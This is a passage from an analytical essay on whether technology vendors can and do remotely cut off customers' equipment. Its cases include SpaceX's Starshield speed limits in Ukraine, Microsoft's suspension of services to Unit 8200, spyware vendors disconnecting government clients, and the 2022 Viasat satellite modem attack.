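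The failures looked deliberate. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Ukraine had driven Starshield-equipped vehicles into other European countries for speed tests, and the terminals had worked normally there. Broken terminals would have failed in both places. An accidental fault is also unlikely to produce a cutoff at a round 100 miles an hour that lasts more than a week.

A mistake may still explain part of the first night. Terminals failed at speeds as low as 72 km/h, close to the 75 km/h limit that Kyiv had requested for ordinary Starlink in early 2026. Perhaps someone removed an exemption for Starshield or applied the ordinary rule to it by accident, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, Ukraine had helped create the tool that SpaceX later used against it.

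### Who slowed Starshield

Musk wrote on X that "Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government", and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits on speed. On 15 October Reuters reported that two American officials and a Western official backed his account, saying the order came from inside the White House. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. The officials did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had asked the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and had been told it was a White House decision.

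The administration denied it in several ways. A senior official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer when asked about other officials. It also blamed a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). On 17 October the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that "no one at the White House" had ordered a slowdown. "It sort of happened," he said, adding that he understood the service had been restored. Zelensky told reporters the same day that the limit was still in place.

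On 20 October The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the limit. According to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026), the Journal's sources said he and President Trump had discussed the decision afterwards, and some said they had also spoken beforehand. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions. Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026). Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."

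Several of these accounts can be true together. Someone in the White House could have asked for the slowdown, and Musk could then have told his engineers to carry it out. A source quoted by The Telegraph described something similar, saying that Trump and Musk "were both in it". Hegseth's denial is also compatible with this, because the officials cited by Reuters said only that Pentagon leaders had received a message, and the White House could have dealt with Musk directly. But Rubio's denial contradicts the Reuters story, and Trump's remark about Musk contradicts the Journal and CBS reports.

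Musk's claim about ownership is also doubtful, because "Starshield" can mean two things. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including spy satellites, and Musk's claim may well be true of those. But in a letter to Musk, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described Ukraine's Starshield as a service that the government buys under a contract and that runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites (Himes, 2026). If that is right, SpaceX operates the network and would be physically able to change the service, whether or not the contract allows it.

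*Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) recounts a CNN report, based on a single source, that SpaceX executives and defence officials privately told some members of Congress in November that the original decision had come from the White House. This supports Reuters' account, though SpaceX and the Pentagon both had a reason to blame someone else. Most likely, somebody in the White House wanted the limit and Musk agreed to it, but the evidence does not rule out that Musk acted first and told Trump later.

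### Pressure over the refineries

If the White House did give the order, it was probably because Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. He blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections in November. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with the strikes. American officials also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches. The Starshield links began to fail five days after the meeting.

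If the speed limit was meant to protect Russian refineries, it restricted the wrong drones, because those it affected relied on Starshield over Ukrainian territory. It would have been a punishment rather than a veto on a particular use of force, since it took away some of Ukraine's air defence to change how Ukraine used other weapons. It did not stop the refinery strikes, which Ukraine had paused after Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets and resumed on 15 October, the day after its drones lost their links.

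Musk gave another reason on 24 October, writing that Ukraine's military had violated the terms of the commercial Starlink service by using it for drone attacks, and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" the week before. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky on defence technology, replied that restrictions already prevented Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- and long-range strikes. Musk's explanation also does not cover the interceptors, which used Starshield and were defending Ukrainian cities.

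### November: a limit that SpaceX says it did not impose

Zelensky announced on 24 October that the network was again working at the speeds Ukraine needed. The limit had lasted ten days. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that it returned less than three weeks later. On 12 November Zelensky complained of "systematic speed restrictions" along the front and over occupied territory. SpaceX told Axios the same day, "This is false. There has been no change."

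Ukraine's defence ministry later described a 161 km/h limit over all Russian-occupied territory and no limit in Kyiv-held areas (UNITED24 Media, *Starshield Speed Limits Hit All Russian-Occupied Ukraine, but Not Kyiv-Controlled Areas*). The November restriction was therefore a speed limit inside a geofence, and it is hard to think of a technical fault that would follow the boundary of occupied territory. A senior member of the Ukrainian military described the same pattern to the Kyiv Independent and concluded that somebody had made a political decision (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

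SpaceX's statement might still be literally true. If the company never fully restored service over the occupied areas in October, it would not have had to change anything in November. Himes seems to have suspected this, since he wrote that SpaceX had restored "some" of the service and asked which parts of Ukraine were receiving it. But Zelensky had declared the October problem solved, and he dated the new restrictions to about 9 November. He also said that SpaceX had blamed a technical issue, an explanation he did not believe.

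Zelensky objected to the boundary, arguing that by treating the occupied land differently, the United States was "partially recognizing" that it was no longer Ukraine's. SpaceX may not have intended this, but it could not geofence service in a war without choosing a boundary.

The limit was still in place in late November. Two military sources told the Kyiv Independent on 27 November that it was causing heavy losses of strike drones and had forced the army to cancel some missions. The affected drones attack Russian depots, radars and launch sites behind the front. One model, the FP-2, carries up to 200 kilograms of explosives and can fly up to 700 kilometres.

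### What 161 km/h means for air defence

The jet-powered drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities fly at about 400 km/h. In 15 minutes, one covers 100 kilometres, while an interceptor limited to 161 km/h covers about 40. Cook reports that the limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, which suggests they had been flying at around 320 km/h. Even that is too slow to catch a jet drone from behind, so an interceptor has to start ahead of the drone and meet it.

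Suppose a Ukrainian radar detects a drone 60 kilometres from a launch site, nine minutes before it draws level with the site. In that time an interceptor flying at 320 km/h can travel 48 kilometres, but one held to 161 km/h can travel only 24. The speed limit therefore halves the width of the strip a single site can guard, from about 96 kilometres to 48. Protecting a 480-kilometre stretch of front would take ten sites instead of five, each with its own crew and stock of interceptors. In practice the loss is worse, because a pilot needs the most speed in the last seconds before the collision, when losing the link also means missing the target.

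Zelensky said in mid-November that jet-powered drones were getting through to Ukraine's electrical substations because of the limit. The limit surely made interception harder, but Russia was also launching far more of these drones. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 in November, twelve times as many as in August. More substations would probably have been hit even if Starshield had worked perfectly.

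If the speed limit applies only over occupied territory, as the ministry's map indicates, interceptors defending a city in the rest of Ukraine should be able to fly at full speed. But they cannot intercept a drone soon after its launch from the occupied south or east. A drone flying at 400 km/h takes seven and a half minutes to reach a substation 50 kilometres behind the front, so losing the chance of an early interception matters a good deal there. It matters much less for a city 300 kilometres away. Zelensky's complaint and the ministry's map can both be right, but if so, the damage to air defence is concentrated near the front.

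Soldiers disagreed about how much the restrictions hurt the army. Yehor, a soldier near Kupiansk, told Cook that they cost his unit "very valuable time". Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps led the operation around Lyman, said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and that civilians had suffered more. He said this before the November limit, which reportedly led to losses of strike drones.

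### What Congress has found out

On 15 October nine senators from both parties, including Reed, asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to find out whether American officials had approved the disruption or known about it in advance. They also asked about the role of contractors, according to Anadolu Agency's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). The senators were also worried about American diplomats and soldiers in Ukraine, who had lost service during Russian air raids.

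Moring declined to investigate. His office had suggested sending the questions to the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, whose staff replied that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Moring then gave the senators the same answer but left open the chance of a later inquiry. Those two services manage the SpaceX contract and could presumably say whether anyone had changed it, but they are less likely to know what somebody in the White House said to Musk.

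On 19 October, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats responsible for defence spending in the House, wrote to Hegseth, giving him thirty days to report who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. Four days later, a group of members from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House chief of staff (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They argued that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or the president had restricted an ally's military communications, and that both possibilities were alarming. They added that foreign customers would now consider American technology unreliable or open to political interference.

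Himes's staff asked SpaceX several times for a briefing and got no substantive response. In his letter of 20 November, he threatened to withhold support for funding other systems that SpaceX is developing for the government. Congress could do this by attaching conditions to the annual intelligence bill, but American forces also depend on SpaceX and might suffer before the company did.

On 6 December, nearly eight weeks after the first links failed, members of Congress still did not know who had given the order. "We don't know what the real answer is there," said Michael McCaul, a House Republican, in an interview quoted in *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Brian Fitzpatrick, another Republican, wanted to question Musk and Hegseth together. That may become easier in January, when Himes is due to become chairman of the committee,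 which could then issue subpoenas. So far he has only been able to ask. Two Democratic senators have already told Musk to preserve his company's records.

### The four restrictions compared

The restrictions differed mainly in whose wishes SpaceX was carrying out.

| | Kherson, September 2022 | Russian terminals, early 2026 | Starshield, October 2026 | Starshield, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
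| Who asked for it? | Nobody, as far as is known | Ukraine | Someone in the White House, according to Reuters' sources | Unknown |
| Who decided? | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | SpaceX, working with Ukraine | Disputed: Musk, the White House or both | Unknown; SpaceX denies any change |
| Did Ukraine's forces get notice? | No | Yes, to register for the whitelist | No | None reported |
| How fast did it take effect? | At once | At once for each rule | Overnight | Apparently at once |
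| Who answered for it? | Nobody; SpaceX disputes the account | SpaceX and Kyiv, openly | Nobody | Nobody |

Ukraine's forces were warned of a restriction, and had someone to complain to, only when their own government had requested it. In the other cases, Ukrainian officials called Washington or ran their own tests to find out what had happened. More than a week into the October restrictions, Ukraine's chief diplomat in Washington told Raufoglu that neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had given Kyiv an answer (*Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*).

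The four cases give little reason to expect a vendor to restrain an abusive force. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion in all of them, and SpaceX clearly restricted the invader only in early 2026. The cases do show that a network operator can affect a battle within hours, far faster than Lockheed Martin could by withholding F-35 parts. If an operator intervened this quickly during a coup, the affected officers might spend the decisive day trying to find out whom to contact.

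The Pentagon's contract made it harder to tell who was responsible for restrictions on the service. In 2022 SpaceX was still giving away much of the service, and suspicion fell on Musk alone. By 2026 the government was paying, so Musk could say that the president controlled the service, while the administration could say that it had issued no order. A clause requiring a named official to sign any restriction would have ruled out one of those answers, but the public cannot see whether the contract includes such a clause.

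Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said that "there shouldn't be anybody who sits at home and has a switch" except the president. He raised the possibility of a Pentagon-owned satellite system. Such a system would answer the objection to Musk's power, and American commanders who lost a link would at least know who had made the decision. If Reuters' sources are right, it would not have helped Ukraine in October, because the person with the switch was already working for the president.

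## Which users have been cut off and which have not

Three of SpaceX's four Starlink restrictions weakened a country that was defending itself. A case would be evidence that an external veto can work only if the vendor cut off a force that was abusing people and the force then found it hard to carry on. Some companies have cut off abusive governments, though mostly from surveillance software and cloud services rather than weapons. How readily they acted has depended a good deal on who the user was.

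### Thieves and enemies

Users who were never meant to have a product are the easiest to cut off. Whoever locked the Melitopol harvesters lost no customer by doing so, and SpaceX lost none when it cut off the terminals that Russian forces had smuggled in.

In September 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, who runs Chechnya and is loyal to Vladimir Putin, said that Elon Musk had remotely disabled a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov had sent to the war in Ukraine, and that his men had to tow it away. A month earlier Kadyrov had posted a video of himself driving the truck, an electric pickup, with a machine gun mounted on the back. He described it as a gift from Musk, who runs Tesla. Musk denied giving it to him.

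It is technically possible that Tesla disabled the truck remotely, because its cars have a built-in data connection, but neither Tesla nor Musk has publicly confirmed it. A truck near the front can also break down on its own. Kadyrov soon showed off two more armed Cybertrucks that he said were working well. If Tesla did stop the first one, it apparently did not stop the others, and Kadyrov lost very little. He had publicized the misuse himself, so nobody had to uncover it.

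### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's withdrawal of service from Unit 8200 is the best-documented case involving a powerful military customer. Unit 8200 is Israel's military signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. The withdrawal began when the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, for mass surveillance. The unit was collecting millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, which its officers could play back and analyse. The Guardian's later report, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, traces the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander.

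Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier in 2025 and cleared itself, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited the use the Guardian had described. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including some for cloud storage and AI, to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

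Microsoft could find out little by itself because its privacy commitments kept it from looking at what customers stored. Its reviewers worked instead from the company's own accounts, emails and other business records. These supported parts of the Guardian's story, showing that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources "had information we could not access".

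Some people at Microsoft may have known more. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other executives left in May 2026, after a team from abroad examined the branch's dealings with the defence ministry. Ynetnews reported that the team was particularly interested in whether the branch had reported reliably to headquarters. Microsoft has also promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An engineer with an Israeli clearance might see how the army uses a product and be legally unable to tell anyone in the United States.

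Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. Sources cited by the Irish Examiner said the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the Guardian's first story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Sending 8,000 terabytes takes about a week at 100 gigabits a second and about five weeks at 20. Microsoft cut off the unit seven weeks after the Guardian's story, which left enough time at either speed. It could have frozen the storage while it investigated, but that would have meant punishing a customer on the basis of a newspaper article.

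Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings reached Amazon. If they did, Amazon is less likely to cut off Israel's access to them. Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Nimbus, and the Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids them to suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

Microsoft also cut off only part of what it supplied. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in early June 2026, says that the company still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. In May EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that the company had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. The Decoder pointed out that the final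 report does not mention the departures in Israel, and that nobody had ever examined the military's data.

Lawfare treated the case as evidence that companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches" against state surveillance. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes act against an important foreign military, and that a vendor of hosted services can do so without anyone's help. But Unit 8200 apparently kept its recordings and had another supplier in mind, so it probably lost time, money and some useful software rather than the ability to spy on Palestinians. Microsoft also acted under unusual pressure. Employees had been protesting for months, and a group of 60 investors had demanded a report on human rights abuses involving its products.

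### NSO's disconnected customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that takes messages and other data from a target's phone. Of the vendors discussed here, it provides the clearest example of a kill switch. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) describes a remote command that shuts down a customer's whole system and disconnects it from every phone it has infected, after which the customer cannot restart it.

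NSO has disconnected customers several times. In 2021 it said it had cut off five since 2016, losing $100 million in revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post. According to its 2023 report, it had suspended or terminated six since the start of 2021, losing $57 million. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, an article from January 2026, includes one more for 2024. NSO names none of them. In WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, an employee of the company testified under oath that it had disconnected ten customers because their abuses were so severe. That figure is compatible with the company's reports, because the five and the six may overlap. Ten would be about a sixth of the 60 customers NSO had in 2021, although its customers changed over the years.

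NSO rarely discovered the abuse itself. In 2020 it looked into 12 allegations, 11 of which came from external whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups, according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021). Seven went no further, because NSO had too little information or the allegation clearly did not concern its product. Of the five it investigated fully, one ended in termination, two led to new safeguards, and two were still open when the report came out. Between 2021 and 2023, the "vast majority" of allegations again came from outside the company.

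NSO says it cannot see whom its customers are spying on. Pegasus keeps a log that the customer cannot alter, but NSO's staff may read it only with the customer's permission. NSO can cut off a customer that refuses, which gives it a fairly strong way to investigate once somebody has complained. This power does not help a victim who never learns of the infection.

Court documents cast some doubt on NSO's claim of ignorance. An employee testified that a customer needed only to enter a phone number and "the rest is done automatically by the system", according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. WhatsApp argued that NSO, rather than its customers, was therefore operating the spyware. NSO maintained that only its clients operate the system and that its staff cannot see the intelligence they gather, The Record reported. NSO could run the system that infects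 phones without seeing what its clients collect, but it could then presumably check more of the phone numbers they enter.

Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, is the only well-known victim in the cases where NSO disconnected a customer. An English judge found that the sheikh's agents had hacked her phone and those of her lawyers during the couple's dispute over their children. NSO deserves some credit for warning her. In August 2020 Cherie Blair, a British lawyer advising the company, telephoned one of Haya's lawyers. At about the same time, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, independently detected the hacking and raised the alarm.

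Outsiders found most of the other known abuses, often years afterwards. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* recounts how more than 80 journalists worked through a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers in 2021, all selected by NSO's clients. Amnesty International ran forensic tests on the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and found that it had been hacked a few days after his murder in 2018. NSO denied that its technology had been used to monitor Khashoggi or the family members the journalists had asked about.

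A customer that has been cut off may also regain access. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Saudi Arabia's Pegasus system had begun to fail in 2020, after Israel's defence ministry declined to renew the licence because of Saudi abuses. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose government wanted Saudi airspace open to Israeli flights. Netanyahu's office then had the licence renewed, putting access to the airspace ahead of the ministry's good evidence of abuse.

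Even customers who permanently lose Pegasus have alternatives, since several other companies sell phone spyware and some governments have their own. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers working for the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had used a different tool to break into iPhones. Losing Pegasus would have inconvenienced the Emirati authorities, but they could probably still have hacked phones.

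### Who ended Italy's contract

Paragon, a younger Israeli spyware company, had presented itself as a more careful alternative to NSO. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp announced that about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists, had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea.

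About a week later the Guardian and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Paragon had terminated its contract with Italy for breaking its terms. An Italian minister then told parliament that the contract was still in force. Two days later, the government said it had suspended its use of Graphite.

Italy's parliamentary committee on the intelligence services reported in June that the two sides had first suspended the contract and then agreed to end it. The committee found that the services had monitored Casarini lawfully, and it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon disputed this account, telling Haaretz that it had ended the contracts because the Italian authorities declined its offer to help find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italy's intelligence department replied that it had rejected the offer because the check would have exposed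 secret information to a private company.

Both sides had a reason to claim the decision. Paragon wanted to be known for dropping customers who misbehaved, and the Italian government would not have wanted to admit that a supplier had dropped it. They agree that Italy stopped using Graphite in February, soon after WhatsApp's announcement, and early newspaper reports make it likely that Paragon acted first. Days after the committee's report, the Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had also infected the phone of a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, but it did not establish which government was responsible.

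WhatsApp, whose service the spyware had exploited, had uncovered the targeting with help from the Citizen Lab. Italy lost Graphite but may not have lost much capability, since it has a large spyware industry of its own. A vendor may be able to prove little even against a customer it suspects. Paragon could end the contract, but it needed Italy's cooperation to learn whether its suspicion was right.

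### Unlocked phones in Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes equipment that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that the Serbian police and intelligence service had used it to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, sometimes while the owners were being questioned at a police station. Amnesty said they then installed spyware, which it named NoviSpy.

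Ten weeks after Amnesty's first report, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products. A few days later, Amnesty published evidence that the police had used Cellebrite's equipment on a student protester's phone on 25 December, nine days after the first report, so publicity alone had evidently not deterred them.

It is unclear how much the Serbian authorities lost. Without Cellebrite, they would find it harder to get into a locked phone to install NoviSpy by hand. But Amnesty also found that somebody had targeted Serbian journalists with Pegasus in February 2025, the month Cellebrite acted (Apostol, 2026, *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*). Pegasus can infect a phone remotely, so nobody has to seize and unlock it first.

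Stopping sales does not always stop use either. Cellebrite said in 2021 that it would no longer sell to Russia, after a lawyer showed that investigators had used its equipment against the opposition. Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using it. A device already in a police laboratory can keep working at least until its licence runs out or it can no longer get into newer phones.

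### The vendor's own government

No well-documented case is publicly known in which a vendor disabled equipment that its own government was using for repression. This seriously weakens the argument for an external veto, because a ruler can choose to buy only from domestic vendors.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred American police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. It later extended the ban indefinitely. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had to stop using Rekognition after several years. The ban came fairly close to cutting police off for repression, but Amazon did not accuse any force of using the service that way. It was responding to worries that the technology was less accurate for darker faces and that Congress had not regulated it. Police could still turn to competitors such as Clearview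 AI.

In September 2019 Seth Vargo, a programmer, learned that Chef, an American software company where he had once worked, was supplying the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Acting alone, he deleted open-source code that he had written and that Chef's customers relied on, which disrupted some of their systems. Chef restored a copy within hours. Its chief executive at first defended the contract, but after employees protested he said that Chef would let it run until it expired and not renew it.

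Other vendors have refused certain uses in advance, as Anthropic did with its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. In 2022 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that police in Israel, where NSO is based, were using its Pegasus spyware. An official inquiry found no sign that they had hacked phones without a court order, but it did find that the system had collected more than the law allowed. NSO is not known to have disconnected the police.

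The cases suggest that vendors are less likely to intervene, and less effective when they do, the closer the user is to the vendor's own government.

| User | Cases | Who found the misuse? | Did the vendor cut the user off? | Did the user lose the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Melitopol harvesters | The dealer that lost the machines | Somebody locked them, perhaps the dealer | For a time; the looters tried to break the lock |
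| Enemy with smuggled equipment | Russian Starlink terminals | Ukraine | Yes | Largely, with no equal substitute |
| Enemy with smuggled equipment | Kadyrov's Cybertruck | Nobody had to; he posted a video | Unconfirmed | No; he showed two more |
| Foreign client | About ten NSO customers | Mostly journalists, researchers and campaigners | Yes | They lost Pegasus, but could buy other spyware |
| Foreign client | Serbian police and intelligence | Amnesty International | Yes, after ten weeks | Partly; they had other tools |
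| Allied government | Unit 8200 | Journalists and their sources | From some services, after seven weeks | Probably not |
| Allied government | Italy | WhatsApp and the Citizen Lab | Disputed | It lost Graphite, but has domestic suppliers |
| Vendor's own government | None known | – | – | – |

Russia lost the most, and it was using a network with no good substitute. The surveillance customers could choose among several suppliers. A police force that depended on one company's robots might be in a position more like the Russian army's than Unit 8200's, though no vendor has yet had to decide whether to cut off such a force.

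### Whether arms suppliers gain influence

Governments have supplied weapons to other governments for much longer than companies have sold cloud services, and political scientists have studied whether this gives the supplier any influence. Their evidence applies only indirectly to companies, since a state can use threats and favours that a company cannot, but it covers far more cases than the handful of recent cut-offs.

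In *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, Kinsella (1998) expected arms imports to make a state bolder towards its rivals, but reliance on one or two suppliers to make it more cautious, because they might stop deliveries in a crisis. Kinsella modelled how hostile the foreign policy of nine states in long-running rivalries was each year during the Cold War, allowing the effect of arms imports to vary with how concentrated each state's suppliers were. For some of the nine, imports were associated with more hostile behaviour, and dependence weakened that association. Realistic changes in dependence and imports shifted predicted hostility by 5–25% of its average level.

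That effect is noticeable, but it is hardly a veto. If a state's hostility averaged 100 on some scale, the supplier's hold over it might change that by between 5 and 25 points. Who the supplier is may matter too. Kinsella's later paper, *Arms Transfers, Dependence, and Regional Stability*, suggests that Soviet weapons were more destabilising than American ones, which Kinsella linked to the Soviet Union's wish to change the international order.

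*Arms as Influence* (1994) analysed 191 attempts by the United States to use its weapons as leverage between 1950 and 1992, and tested 16 factors that might explain which succeeded. The United States did better when it offered rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, when the recipient had a civilian government, and when it supplied more of the recipient's weapons. It also did better in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful.

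Almost everything on that list except the supplier's share counts against using a cut-off to stop repression. The vendor would be threatening a government, not rewarding it, to change how it treats its own people, and that government might well be run by soldiers. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, similarly concluded that arms sales are more likely to affect a customer's foreign policy than its domestic policy. However, these studies measure political pressure, and a vendor with daily control over a robot can stop it without persuading anyone.

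The vendor still has to be willing to withhold weapons. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, used American archives to compare Taiwan and Pakistan during the Cold War, and found that even a superpower can feel unable to refuse a much weaker customer. The United States wanted better relations with China in the 1970s, and selling arms to Taiwan got in the way. "The US does not need Taiwan," Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said. But Taiwan had been a loyal ally, and its leaders kept warning that others in Europe and Asia were watching how Washington treated it. American officials repeated this worry privately. They approved Taiwanese production of a fighter jet in 1972, and arms sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even as Washington cut formal ties.

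Pakistan made the same complaint, and the United States had stronger strategic reasons to want its help. But Pakistan's claims of betrayed loyalty failed because it had courted China and threatened to buy elsewhere. Spindel concludes that loyal customers get leverage from the supplier's fear for its reputation, and that arms sales gave Washington little leverage.

Two cases cannot show how common this is, and Spindel mainly explains why a supplier keeps delivering rather than what a customer does when deliveries stop. The finding is compatible with Kinsella's, since a government may avoid a risky war for fear of losing its weapons and still be fairly sure that its supplier will tolerate repression at home.

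Companies have the same worry about their reputation. A cloud company that suspends one defence ministry must reassure all the others, and Microsoft promised more "predictability for our customers" in its final summary. A vendor will therefore probably find it easiest to drop a customer whom other customers regard as a special case, such as a thief or a sanctioned warlord.

American officials and arms companies often argue that a customer who is cut off will buy from a rival. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* challenges how readily policymakers assume this. The doubts seem justified for fighter jets, which take years to replace. The assumption fits spyware and cloud storage much better, as Unit 8200's reported move to Amazon illustrates.

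### Threats and refusals that leave no record

The public record of cut-offs is a poor guide to how often vendors restrain their customers, because a vendor whose threat works doesn't need to cut the customer off. If a police chief drops a plan to spy on a newspaper after a private warning from a vendor, neither the chief nor the vendor has much reason to tell anyone, including the newspaper.

Suppose a spyware company has 60 customers, and 20 of them are tempted to misuse the product. Fear of disconnection deters six. The other 14 go ahead, journalists expose four of them, and the company cuts off three. Outsiders see four scandals and three late disconnections, which makes the vendor's control look almost useless. They don't see the six abuses it prevented or the ten that nobody exposed.

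NSO's reports provide limited evidence of unpublicized refusals to sell. The company said that by 2021 it had turned down more than $300 million in sales because of human rights concerns and would not sell to over 55 countries. It also reported rejecting about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals for the same reason in the year to April 2021. NSO named none of the countries, and it was trying to repair its reputation at the time. The governments it refused may also have bought spyware from other vendors.

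Kinsella's approach partly avoids the problem because it compares how states behaved at different levels of dependence, whether or not anyone cut them off. If fear of an embargo alone restrains a government, the effect can appear in its behaviour. A similar study of vendors would need data on which police forces depend on which companies, and both usually keep that secret.

Secrecy could also hide cases in which a vendor refused its own government. A company that declined to renew an interior ministry's licences might face a gag order, or might stay silent to protect its other contracts. But if a vendor stopped a large police operation during a crackdown, that would be hard to hide from the officers or the people they were policing. The lack of any known case is weak evidence against private refusals, but much stronger evidence that vendors have not openly halted their own governments' repression.

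## Whether the power can be made safe and accountable

Even if a vendor never cuts off a customer, an intruder could use the vendor's channel to do so. On 24 February 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, an attacker cut off customers of Viasat, an American satellite company, in this way. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives the sequence. At 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic. Staff at Viasat and at Skylogic, which operated the network for it, tried to force those modems offline, but others took their place. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe began dropping off the network. Tens of thousands dropped off over the next 45 minutes or so and did not try to reconnect.

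The attacker had entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device for connecting to a private network from outside, and reached the part of the network from which operators manage the modems. The attacker then sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory. Most of the active modems in Ukraine failed, as did those of tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating power. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia.

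A factory reset could revive a modem, and Viasat repaired some over the air. But nearly five weeks after the attack, it had shipped almost 30,000 replacements and was still supplying more. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or its update system. An attacker could therefore disable customers' equipment with an ordinary maintenance command even if the vendor kept its signing key perfectly secure.

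Equipment that depends on a vendor can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025 Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that SpaceX's head of Starlink engineering apologised and blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that combat missions continued without live video, according to *Global Starlink Failure Temporarily Shuts Down Ukraine’s Military Comms* (Kohanets). A Ukrainian quoted in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* warned that without the connection "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone", and called for local systems that do not rely on the internet. Rules about who may give orders would not have prevented this outage, but a drone with a one-day licence and its own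 radio link could have kept flying.

### A channel that can only stop

Designers could make equipment accept only one remote command, to stop, so that an intruder or a chief executive could ground a fleet but not redirect it.

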